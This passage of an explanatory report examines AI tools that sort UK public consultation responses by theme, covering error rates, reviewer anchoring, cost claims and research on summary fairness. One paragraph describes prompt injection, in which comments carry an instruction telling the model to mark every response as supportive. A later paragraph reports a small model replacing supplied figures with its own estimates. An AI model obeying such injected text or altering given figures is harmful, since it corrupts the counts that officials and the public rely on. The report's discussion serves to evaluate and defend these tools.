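Once the list of themes is settled, ThemeFinder sends the model 20 comments at a time, along with the full list, and asks it to match comments to themes. ThemeFinder then checks that the identification numbers in the results match the ones it sent. It returns a separate list of comments it failed to process at this stage, and staff need to read those themselves. It discards the equivalent list from the theme-generation stage, so a failure there could go unnoticed.

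The model can only apply the themes on its list, so the tool depends heavily on the list being right before matching begins. An "Other" label is supposed to cover anything else, but in the Scottish trial the model used it 47 times and reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers later concluded that most of these points had been on the long list before themes were merged. In the later trial on disability benefits, only the reviewers could choose "None of the above".

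The 2025 version of Consult also asked the model to give a reason for each label. Reasons help a person check the labels, but the model generates them too, so they can also be wrong. When Imbue asked models from 2023 to reason before answering, they sometimes cited evidence that was not in the comment and reported concerns the writer had not expressed. A quotation is easier to verify because software can search the comment for the exact words. Turobov and Coyle's protocol required a quotation for every label.

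Comments can also contain text meant for the model, such as an instruction to mark every response as supportive. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and the Department for Transport lists testing for it among its continuing safety work. Because ThemeFinder puts 20 comments in one prompt, a successful attack might also change the labels on the other 19.

### Why several models vote

The Consultation Analysis Tool has several models from Google's Gemini family label each comment and keeps a label only if most of them assign it. The reasoning is statistical. Suppose that three models each make a mistake on a given label with probability *e*, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

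3*e*² − 2*e*³.

If three models make errors independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each wrongly adds a theme to 2% of the comments that lack it, the majority does so for about 0.12%.

Real models fall short of this because their mistakes are not independent. If one model misreads a sarcastic comment, another often will too, particularly when both come from the same company and have similar training. If all three always made the same mistakes, voting would change nothing. The department found that voting improved the results, especially the ranking of themes by frequency, so the models' errors must differ to some extent. The errors of models from different companies would probably differ more.

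Voting also helps because a single model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its labels are wrong. The department examined the probabilities its model assigned to its own answers, hoping that low values would mark doubtful labels. The probabilities were close to 1 every time, even when human reviewers thought the label was wrong. Disagreement among models may be a better signal, and the department suggests using it to choose which comments a person should read.

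### Scoring the labels

Researchers usually judge theme mapping by comparing a model's labels with a person's. Suppose a model assigns themes A and B to a comment, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C. Every label from the model is right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

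Here the F1 score is 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (5/3), or 0.8. If the model had assigned A, B and D, precision, recall and the F1 score would all be 2/3. A partly correct answer therefore earns partial credit. The reviewer's choices count as correct, although another reviewer might well have left out C.

Both British teams score each response and then average the scores, so a response with nine themes counts no more than a response with one. If neither the model nor the reviewer assigned any theme, the score is undefined. The Incubator drops those responses, while the Department for Transport scores them as 1, which changed its overall results by at most one percentage point. The main averages in the UK trials ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93.

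An F1 score averaged over responses can be high even when a model misses a theme entirely. Suppose a model labels everything correctly except that it never assigns "exemption for small firms", a theme in 1% of comments. If each of those comments has three themes, the model's F1 is 0.8 on them and 1 on all the others, so its average is 0.998. An official would see a nearly perfect score and a report in which no one had asked for an exemption. Calculating F1 separately for each theme would reveal the problem, because the score for that theme would be zero.

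### How a small error distorts a minority view

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can badly miscount a rare theme. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments, or 1%, include a request to exempt small firms. The model correctly tags 90% of these, or 90 comments, but it also wrongly tags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. Its count is therefore 288, almost three times the true number.

The model is right about 97.9% of the comments, which sounds excellent. But accuracy has the same weakness as raw agreement between readers, and a program that never tagged anything would score about 99%. The wrong tags outnumber the right ones because a small share of a very large group can easily exceed a large share of a small one. The same error rates have quite different effects on themes of different sizes:

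| Comments that raise the point | Correctly tagged | Wrongly tagged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 120 | 3,720 |

The model slightly undercounts the most common theme and greatly overcounts the rarest. As a result, a point that 100 people made looks only a little more popular than one that 10 people made. At these error rates, the count is accurate only for a theme that appears in about one of every six comments.

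An inflated count can hurt the minority. More than two-thirds of the comments under their theme are about something else, so an official who reads a handful may conclude that the theme is confused or trivial. Different error rates would make the count too low instead. A model that applied the tag more sparingly, finding 40% of the 100 comments and wrongly tagging only 0.1% of the rest, would report 50.

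If analysts know how often the model finds a theme (*r*) and how often it wrongly adds it (*f*), they can correct the count:

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) gives 1%. But for a rare theme, the answer depends heavily on *f*. An analyst would calculate 43 comments if they believed *f* was 2.5%, and 156 if they believed it was 1.5%. They could not reliably tell those rates apart by checking 500 comments by hand.

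A simpler remedy is to have a person read all 288 tagged comments. At a minute each, this takes under five hours and removes the 198 mistakes, leaving 90 genuine requests, but it doesn't recover the ten that the model missed. A majority vote among three models could reduce both kinds of error. With these error rates, the vote would tag about 109 comments if the models' mistakes were independent, but still 288 if they all made the same mistakes.

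As a further test, the Incubator compares the ranking of themes, because its team reasons that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact numbers. In the disability benefits trial, it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses because small changes in their counts can move them several places. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing the main findings, but it means the test offers little protection for minority views, which sorting errors distort most.

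### What a confidence interval covers

The Consultation Analysis Tool gives each theme's share with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping. Given 10,000 sorted comments, the software draws 10,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the theme's share in that new set, repeats the process 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

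For the 288 comments in the example, the interval would run from roughly 255 to 321. It misses the true number, 100, by a wide margin because every redrawn set contains the same wrong labels. More comments would make this worse. With 100,000 comments and the same error rates, the tool would report 2,880 with an interval of about 2,780 to 2,980, but the true number would be 1,000.

The interval shows how much the share might vary if a different but comparable set of people had commented. That is useful for a poll with a random sample, but it doesn't account for people choosing whether to comment. If an official only wants to know how many of these 10,000 comments raised a point, there is no sampling error, because the tool processed all of them. The uncertainty in that count comes from the labels and the choice of themes, which the interval doesn't cover.

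This weakens one of the department's arguments for how it divides the work. The department makes a formal check of the labels optional so that staff can spend their time on the theme list, and it justifies this partly by its accuracy results and partly by the intervals. The accuracy results are a fair reason, but the intervals are not, because they would be just as narrow if the labels were poor. A sound range for a rare theme would have to include error rates from a hand-checked sample, and it would often be very wide.

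An interval around an F1 score shows how precisely the average score was measured, but not how large the error is in the count for any particular theme. In the disability benefits trial, for example, the Incubator's average score was measured precisely, at 0.816 with an interval of 0.813 to 0.818.

### Writing the summary

People write the final report in both designs. DSIT describes Consult's output as a first stage that officials should check and analyse further before using it. At the Department for Transport, officials read responses to find quotations that represent the main views. This gives them another chance to catch wrong labels, but they could also quote the most articulate supporter and the angriest opponent.

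One shortcut is to give a model a large batch of comments and ask for a single summary, which takes one instruction and no list of themes. The summary may also preserve connections between arguments that sorting by theme can hide, for example that many people who want labels also oppose audits. A table of themes shows how many people mentioned each subject, but it shows that connection only if someone counts the overlap.

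Imbue stopped asking for summaries early in its project because the summaries "often hid important content" and misrepresented commenters' concerns. Instead, it asked 15 yes-or-no questions about each comment, such as whether the writer worried about privacy. The models it used are now old, and later experiments have measured omissions more carefully, but part of the problem is how much a summary has to compress. A 1,000-word summary of 10,000 comments has one word for every ten comments, so the model has to leave out most points, and it doesn't list the ones it omits.

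A single summary is also hard to trace. If it states that "many small businesses" objected to audits, a reader can't tell which comments "many" refers to. A model can add references to particular comments on request, but they show only where the included points came from. Once the comments are sorted by theme, an official can pull up every comment with a given theme, or with no theme, and look for what the list of themes missed.

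The two methods can work together. Software can sort the comments, and a model can then draft a summary of each theme, much as the US health department's tool did for Head Start. The draft may leave out the translator's request, but an official could check by reading the 288 comments under one theme instead of all 10,000.

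## Official trials in which staff checked the model's sorting

British officials have checked Consult's labels on tens of thousands of responses. They usually saw the model's labels first and changed any they disagreed with. The Department for Transport checked its Consultation Analysis Tool the same way and also ran a blind evaluation, in which people sorted the same responses without seeing the model's answers. The tool scored much lower in the blind evaluation, which affects how far readers can trust the other trials.

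### Consult's first live consultation

The Scottish Government's consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers drew about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided up the answers to its six open questions, so one person checked each answer. That person saw the answer next to a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and could tick or untick boxes. According to DSIT's *government built humphrey ai tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, experts "manually reviewed every response too". In this review they edited the model's work, which is easier than sorting from scratch.

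Makinson and colleagues reported that the officials left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of answers and that the average F1 score was 0.76. The officials added 1,671 labels, removed 763 and spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer.

The evaluation describes the rankings of themes before and after these changes as near-identical, but the top two themes swapped places on the question with the fewest themes. Consult found one in 318 answers and the other in 277. After the officials' changes, the counts were 250 and 329. A summary based on Consult's original counts would have named the wrong theme as the most common. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

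No two officials checked the same answer, so the trial could not measure how closely they would have agreed. For comparison, Makinson and colleagues cited an earlier, unpublished trial in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. By that standard, Consult did slightly worse than a second reviewer would have.

### The disability benefits trial

The Department for Work and Pensions ran a much larger trial in 2025 to decide whether to use Consult on its full consultation about disability benefits. In total, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first round, two people separately checked each of 17,000 answers. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second round one person checked each of 70,738 answers.

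In the first round, the two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of answers and scored 0.710 against each other. In the second round, reviewers left Consult's sorting unchanged for 73% of answers, and Consult scored 0.816. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other.

Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer. Answers reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which takes about eight seconds to read at four words a second. That leaves perhaps ten seconds to compare the answer with the list of themes, enough to confirm a label that looks right but not much time to search for a missing one. Even so, reviewers in the second round added 19,047 labels and removed only 6,498. The Incubator infers that people assigned themes more readily than Consult did. If hurried reviewers also overlooked some missing labels,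 Consult missed more labels than these figures suggest.

Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers. The evaluation reasonably treats this low rate as a sign that the list had no common gaps. The rate still amounts to about 3,200 answers making points that no theme covered, and an official looking for unexpected arguments should read those first.

The changes hardly affected the ranking of common themes. The 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of answers moved by half a place on average, and only four moved more than two places. Themes moved more in the Scottish trial, but that trial also ranked rare themes, so the difference doesn't show that Consult had improved.

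The department had to start generating themes before the consultation closed, so later answers might have raised new points. To check, reviewers looked at Consult's labels for 3,400 answers after the deadline, 200 for each question, with one reviewer per answer. Consult's F1 score was 0.849, and the reviewers again left 73% of answers unchanged. This is good evidence that the labels still suited the later answers. A rise in "None of the above" would have been a more direct sign of new themes than the F1 score.

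### Does Consult agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Both reviewers in the first round started from Consult's labels, which gave Consult a large advantage in this comparison. If each reviewer changed one answer in five at random, each would match Consult on 80% of answers. The reviewers would match each other on only about 64%, which is the share that both left alone (0.8 × 0.8), plus the few answers they happened to change in the same way. Consult would agree with each reviewer more often than they agreed with each other, even though their changes were random.

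More generally, if two reviewers each independently leave a share *u* of answers unchanged, they will match each other on roughly *u*², which is smaller than *u*. The result in the benefits trial is therefore to be expected whenever reviewers leave most labels unchanged, whether because the labels are good or because the reviewers simply trust them.

It would be more informative if the reviewers agreed with each other more than with Consult, as they would if both corrected its obvious mistakes in the same way. This may have happened with the answers that a campaign website collected for the same consultation. In the first round, with 1,000 answers to each of three questions, Consult's agreement scores with the two sets of reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers' score with each other was about 0.48. The difference is small enough to be chance, but scores this low also mean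 that the reviewers changed a great many labels rather than simply approving them.

In the second round, with 500 campaign answers per question and one reviewer for each, Consult's score jumped to about 0.86. The Incubator took the two rounds as a sign that Consult agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, and may do better. But the jump is a reason to doubt any comparison between rounds. If the Incubator had compared the campaign scores as it compared the main ones, Consult would have beaten people's agreement with each other by 0.86 to 0.48, although it was slightly behind in the only round that measured both.

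The most likely explanation for the jump is that the themes had become clearer. In the main trial too, policy experts gave feedback on the themes between rounds, so the headline result compares Consult's score on the revised list with people's agreement on the old one. A clearer list should also help two people agree, but nobody measured agreement on the revised list. Two reviewers could have tested this by each sorting the same few thousand second-round answers.

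### The Independent Water Commission

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes a similar claim about the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. It reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The experts' task was to "check the results", so they too probably started from Consult's labels.

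The press release gives more prominence to another comparison, in which Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the groups differed on 45% of answers, and Consult could match at most one group on each of those. It must therefore have matched both groups on between 38% and 55% of all answers, which means it matched a single group between about 60% and 69% of the time on average. That is still better than 55%, but the lead is at most half as large as it first appears.

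The press release also credits Consult with sorting over 50,000 responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114, of which about 96% came through campaigns by four organizations. It merged campaign answers with the rest only where the questions matched its own. It separately considered two campaigns with 4,146 responses because they had not followed its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and others.

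The experts spent 22 hours checking, enough time for roughly 3,400 to 4,200 answers at the pace of the other two trials, so they must have checked a sample. Outsiders would need the submissions to repeat the exercise. In *Independent Water Commission*, Hardy (2025), an environment minister, told Parliament that the Commission, not the government, had to decide whether to publish them.

### What happened when people did not see the labels

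In a blind evaluation, the Department for Transport tested the Consultation Analysis Tool on about 9,100 answers to 11 questions. The department's researchers or trained crowd workers had already sorted these answers by theme, and the tool then sorted them using the same lists of themes. Its F1 score averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions. In live pilots, where social researchers corrected the tool's labels on 720 answers to seven questions, it scored 0.93.

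| Trial | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | Tool against people (F1) | People against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, Water Commission | Probably | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710, in an earlier round |
| Consult, benefits campaign, first round | Yes | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Consult, benefits campaign, second round | Yes | 0.86 | Not measured |
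| Consultation Analysis Tool, blind | No | 0.75 | Measured with kappa |
| Consultation Analysis Tool, live | Yes | 0.93 | Measured with kappa |

The department tested the tool's theme lists in both ways too. In the blind evaluation, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on people's lists, or 75%. In live pilots covering 32 questions, officials edited the tool's list, and the original turned out to contain 90% of the main themes on the final version. (In the blind evaluation, another language model judged whether two themes matched. It made mistakes of its own, so the 75% is approximate.)

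Precision, the share of the tool's output that people also chose, rose far more than recall when people saw that output:

| Task | Precision, blind | Precision, live | Recall, blind | Recall, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing themes | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Labelling answers | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

People working alone came up with half of the themes the tool proposed, but officials who saw the tool's themes kept about nine in ten. Perhaps people miss points when they work alone but recognize them on a list, in which case the blind scores understate the tool's accuracy. But officials may also keep doubtful labels because that is easier than disagreeing with them. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting answer anchoring, and the department acknowledges that it could affect the live results. Reviewers complained that the tool sometimes "read too much between the lines",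 so at least some of the extra labels were wrong.

Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93 may come from using different questions. The tool's blind kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the three questions that the department's researchers sorted.

A gap remains between the blind evaluation and the live pilot even when both cover the department's call for ideas on transport. The tool found an average of 75% of people's themes on three of the call's questions in the blind evaluation, and 84% across all 19 in the live pilot.

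The closest comparison for labels comes from two questions on which the department measured how well social researchers agreed with each other and how well the tool agreed with a person, using 50 answers each. In the blind test, the researchers' kappa was 0.77 and the tool's was 0.60. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, where reviewers saw the tool's labels, the researchers' kappa was 0.75 and the tool's was 0.92. The researchers' agreement was about the same on both questions, and improvements to the tool are unlikely to explain its higher score on the Kharkiv survey, which was its first live pilot. The samples are very small, though, and the researchers in the blind test had written the theme list together, which gave them an advantage over the tool.

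The crowd workers' labels provide the best evidence that a model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other. Three workers sorted each of about 8,500 answers to eight questions without seeing the tool's labels. On all eight questions, the tool's kappa with the workers was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the workers' kappa with each other. The lead is small, and the department concedes that it may have indirectly tuned the tool to these answers during development. Still, the result suggests that the tool can do about as well as one more trained crowd worker. It doesn't show that the tool can match a policy expert, and it is weak evidence about Consult, a different tool.

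The Incubator for AI could test whether Consult's labels influence reviewers by giving the same answers to two groups, one with the model's labels already ticked and one with the boxes empty, and comparing the labels each group chooses. It could also add a few hundred deliberately wrong labels to the app and count how many of them reviewers remove. If reviewers removed nearly all of them, the scores from the existing trials would be much more convincing.

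Even the blind labelling score doesn't account for themes the tool would have missed, because the tool worked from lists of themes that people had made. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models applied themes they had come up with themselves, and the researchers compared the results with labels that people had applied using human-made themes. The best F1 score was 0.45.

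### Do the tools make more mistakes for some groups?

In the benefits trial, the Incubator for AI compared answers from people who reported a health condition or disability with answers from people who did not. Consult scored 0.819 for the first group and 0.815 for the second. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers in both groups, and for 5.8% of answers from people who preferred not to say.

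These results are reassuring on a subject where errors affecting disabled people would have been especially damaging. But any mistake the reviewers missed counted as a success, whoever wrote the answer. The disability category is also very broad. A person with a bad back and a person with a learning disability would both answer yes, but only the person with the learning disability is likely to write in a way that is hard for a model to interpret.

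The Department for Transport ran a similar analysis on blind results, using 3,612 answers from about 1,200 paid participants. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language together explained almost none of the variation in the tool's accuracy. Accuracy scores were 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All the participants came from Prolific, an online platform, so they were probably comfortable with computers and written English. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or over, too few to analyse separately. A national consultation would include many more people from both groups, and nobody yet knows whether the tool works as well on their answers.

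### Claimed savings

The case for both tools rests largely on cost. Consult's project page, which Sobieski quoted on a web-standards mailing list in February 2025, estimated that a consultation with 30,000 responses needs about 25 analysts for three months. The department adds that staff sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation, while its tool processes every response. Software also doesn't get tired, as people do after the first few hundred answers.

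The figure most often cited for Consult is £20 million a year. *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* (Dunton, 2025) reported it as the amount the government could save. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives it as the estimated total that government spends on analysing responses, which Consult "could significantly reduce". The saving must be smaller than the total, because officials still have to approve themes and check labels.

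The Incubator also states that, in initial testing, Consult appeared to be 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. A four-hundredth of £100,000 is £250, close to the £240 it cost to run Consult for the Water Commission, so the comparison seems to leave out staff time. The government equates £20 million with 75,000 working days, or about £267 a day. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking cost roughly £800, bringing the total to just over £1,000. That would still be a large saving, though the total excludes the time officials spent on the theme list.

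The Department for Transport is more cautious because people still design the survey, review the themes and write the report. It estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. It expects to save £1.5 million to £4 million across the roughly 55 consultations it runs each year. This assumes that a typical consultation resembles a medium-sized one, with about 15,000 responses. Two of its four pilots were far smaller, with 377 and about 200 answers.

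The department also estimates that the tool had already saved £0.5 million and 15,000 hours. The time saved is equal to four and a half minutes for each of 200,000 answers, which averaged about 40 words. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have rigorously analysed every answer, which the department notes doesn't always happen. All 15 users who answered a survey said they were likely or very likely to recommend the tool, and some found it useful even for consultations with fewer than 50 responses.

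None of the trials timed a team using one of these tools against a similar team working by hand. The time saved depends on how much of the output people check. In the benefits trial, checking every answer in the second round probably took more than 370 hours, even at 19 seconds each. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response but told the researchers they needed more confidence in the labels first.

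### What has happened since

The government also used Consult to sort about 800 responses on its digital inclusion plan. By September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a few live consultations and could not take on new ones. Most of the promised savings therefore depend on the wider rollout planned for 2027.

The Department for Transport had used its tool on four consultations and calls for evidence by the time it published its evaluation in 2025. It planned to explore arranging themes in broader and narrower levels. On a fifth consultation, about the railways, officials identified the themes by hand before comparing them with the tool's list. This saves much less time than starting with the tool's themes, but the officials form their own view before the model can influence it, and they can still use the list to find points they missed.

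## Experiments on what model summaries leave out or change

In the British trials, models sorted comments by themes that people had settled in advance. Researchers have also tested models with much less help, asking them to name the themes, summarize hundreds of opinions at once or draft a rule. The results look considerably worse, though partly because the researchers measured success differently.

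### When models name the themes

Najera and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium on all 1,260 comments about the US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. For each comment, each model had to choose "support" or "oppose" and name the main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated the exercise with five versions of the instructions.

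The models classified commenters' stances with an average accuracy between 93% and 96% on the 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, and rewording the instructions made little difference. This is encouraging for the CDC's stance tool, although these models, like that tool, had no option for conditional support.

The models agreed far less on themes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each produced about 235 different themes in an average run, and Mistral produced 137. All four models gave the same theme to 18 comments, or 1.4%. For 78% of comments, the four models produced three or four different themes between them. Two officials using different models would have received very different lists of issues, though both could have truthfully reported a stance accuracy above 90%.

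Some of that disagreement is only about wording. Under one set of instructions, the models labeled one comment opposing the rule "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". The researchers classed this as a deep disagreement, but most readers would think the four labels meant roughly the same thing. When the researchers compared whole lists of themes, runs of different models shared 3% of their labels on average, and runs of the same model with reworded instructions shared 13%. Because even the same model's lists overlap so little when its instructions are reworded, a low overlap is weak evidence that two models understood the comments differently.

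In a smaller test on 40 comments, the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings, and the models' labels for the same comment still often fell into different groups. Differences in wording therefore don't fully explain the models' disagreement, but it's hard to say how much they do explain because the grouping required judgment. Software sorted 150 distinct labels into 52 groups, which the researchers then merged by hand into 34.

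Asking for one main argument can also make models disagree even when they all understand the comment perfectly. Suppose a comment makes two equally prominent points, and each of four models picks one at random. All four will pick the same point only one time in eight. With three points, they will agree only one time in 27.

### Giving the models an expert list

The researchers then had the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers drew up for the 2018 study of the same comments. All four models now agreed on 29.9% of comments, and the share of comments to which they gave three or four different themes fell from 78% to 12%. For about half the comments, the models split between two themes.

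Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it, because a model has to fit every comment into an existing category. An argument that has no category on the list could indeed be lost this way. But a list also usefully replaces four names for the same worry with one. The experiment can't separate these two effects, though people could by reading a sample of comments and judging whether each expert category still covers what the open label had captured.

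Theme accuracy, measured against the researchers' labels, was 70% for Gemini, 63% for GPT-5.4, 55% for Llama and 41% for Mistral. Mistral had been the most accurate of the four on stance in the first experiment, at almost 96%. An agency that chose a model for its accuracy on stance could therefore have chosen the least accurate one for sorting arguments by theme.

These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree. The 150 reference labels represent a single reading of the comments. The categories also overlap. "Nutrition", "health" and the relationship between the two are separate categories, and a model that chose "health" where the researchers had chosen "nutrition" got no credit. An accuracy of 70% might be close to what a second person would achieve, or well below it. The gap between Gemini and Mistral is too large to be due to chance, but with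 only 150 comments, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 could be.

These results all come from comments on one rule, and many of those comments were not independent. The researchers found that 475 of the 1,260 were near-copies of nine form letters. Each letter accounts for an average of 53 comments, about 4% of the total, so whether the models agreed about a single letter could noticeably change the overall agreement rate.

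### Whose opinions a written summary covers

A prose summary has no labels to compare, so researchers have asked people whether it reflects their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including whether to accept more refugees and how AI had changed their lives. Five models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then judged how well a summary reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

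The researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of these ratings to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used its predictions to compare summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The language models' overall averages were close, from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

The summaries represented unusual opinions slightly less well than others. Software picked out the opinions that differed most from others on the same side or topic, and the gap for these averaged 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. It appeared for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only about 0.001. In a separate test with 1,000 opinions on US tariffs, the gap reached 0.08, or about 0.6 of a point, for people who believed that most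 Americans disagreed with them. On the question about AI, it was only about 0.02.

Officials would want to know about people with a distinct stake in a decision, like the translator, but the experiment didn't test for them. It defined a minority in two ways, neither of which quite fits that concern, and the two groups hardly overlapped. The opinions the software flagged as unusual included one from a person who used AI for help with brewing kombucha, which a good summary of 1,000 opinions could safely leave out. Some people who described themselves as a minority were only unsure about tariffs.

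The score can't distinguish a view that the summary omits from one that it mentions briefly, and a brief mention may be all a rare view deserves. The same gap would also appear if the trained model gave low scores to oddly worded opinions regardless of what the summary contained, and the comparison with random groups would not reveal this. The result is decent evidence of a small, consistent tendency, but it doesn't reliably show how many minority arguments go missing.

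### Asking a model to check the summary

An agency short of staff might use a second model to check whether a summary is fair. The same researchers tested this by giving general-purpose models the raters' task. The correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The specially trained model reached about 0.48, so its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

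Part of the shortfall may come from the human ratings. Each person rated the summary in light of their own opinion, and nobody measured how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. The raters were also not the people whose opinions the models had summarized, so a low rating could mean that the summary left out the rater's view or that nobody in the sample had expressed it. Even so, a favourable rating from a general-purpose model is weak evidence that a summary is fair.

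### Who disappears from a debate

Parliamentary debates make omissions easier to detect because every speech has a named speaker. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Using only the summary, another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said. Software scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech, from near 0 for a speaker missing from the summary to 1 for a perfect match.

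The researchers scored each speaker separately because scores on common measures barely drop when a summary attributes an argument to the wrong person. In an invented debate about doughnuts, swapping two speakers' positions lowered a standard score only from 0.79 to 0.72, still above the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately correctly ranked the paraphrase above the swapped version, but only by 0.56 to 0.50, so the method is better at finding missing speakers than misrepresented ones.

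When a model summarized a whole debate in one step, people who spoke in the middle usually fared worst. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, two small models, left many of them out entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern.

A longer procedure worked better. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal. It then summarized all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, before combining these into a final text. The study's published coefficients imply the following average scores:

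| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, longer procedure | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, longer procedure | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, longer procedure | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the procedure raised the middle speaker's score by about half, partly by representing the first speaker less well. Phi-4's summaries became balanced across speakers but still represented all of them poorly. The middle step, grouping positions and arguments, mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped it and merged the speech summaries directly, the middle speaker's score rose only to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and stayed at 0.08 for Phi-4.

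In the deliberation experiment, by contrast, the order of up to 1,000 opinions made no clear difference to how well two models' summaries represented them, most likely because people often repeated each other's opinions. If the summary misses one person's complaint about tariffs, someone else has probably made the same complaint, and both will see their view in the text. When a summary misses a member of parliament's speech, no other speech makes the same points. Short public comments from individuals are more like the opinions, while a detailed submission from a hospital or a chip maker is more like a speech.

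Speakers of languages with less material online also scored lower, whether the models worked from the original speeches or the Parliament's official English translations. This effect was smaller than that of speaking order, and some of it may be measurement error, because the software compared English summaries with speeches in their original languages and probably handles Estonian less well than English. Bilingual readers could check this.

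The models, particularly the two Claude models, summarized speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely than speeches by other parties. Cunningham and colleagues traced this gap mainly to the summaries leaving out more of what the other parties' speakers had said. They found little sign that the summaries misrepresented those speakers more.

### Training a model to be fair

Researchers have also tried to make models fairer with extra training. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) used product reviews and political tweets. Each set contained eight to 30 texts from groups with different views, such as positive and negative reviewers. A model summarized the full set, then again without some texts from the best-represented group, and once more without some from the worst-represented group. The researchers trained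 the model to prefer the most balanced of the three summaries to the least balanced.

In tests on three small models, a measure of systematic favouritism towards one group across many summaries fell by roughly two-thirds, from between 1.30 and 1.57 to between 0.43 and 0.50. Imbalance within individual summaries fell by only 12% to 21%, from about 5.1 to between 4.0 and 4.5. Errors can cancel out in the first measure, so a model can score well even if it underrepresents supporters in one summary and opponents in the next. That is a reasonable standard for a website that summarizes thousands of products, but the second measure matters more for a government, which usually publishes one summary per consultation.

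A simpler approach is to have the model count the opinions on each side before it writes the summary. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that this helped most in larger models and when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The effects were modest and inconsistent. On product reviews, one measure of imbalance started at around 30 and usually changed by less than five points. The smallest model sometimes skipped the counting. Supplying the correct counts produced the fairest results, but this requires someone to obtain them beforehand.

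Language models may misreport figures even when they are given the correct ones. In an experiment in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), researchers included the true share of comments on a topic in the prompt. The shares that the models reported were still wrong by an average of seven percentage points. On contested topics such as policing, one small model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes replaced the figure with its own estimate. Officials can avoid this problem by having ordinary software insert the numbers into the finished text.

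### When numbers outweigh arguments

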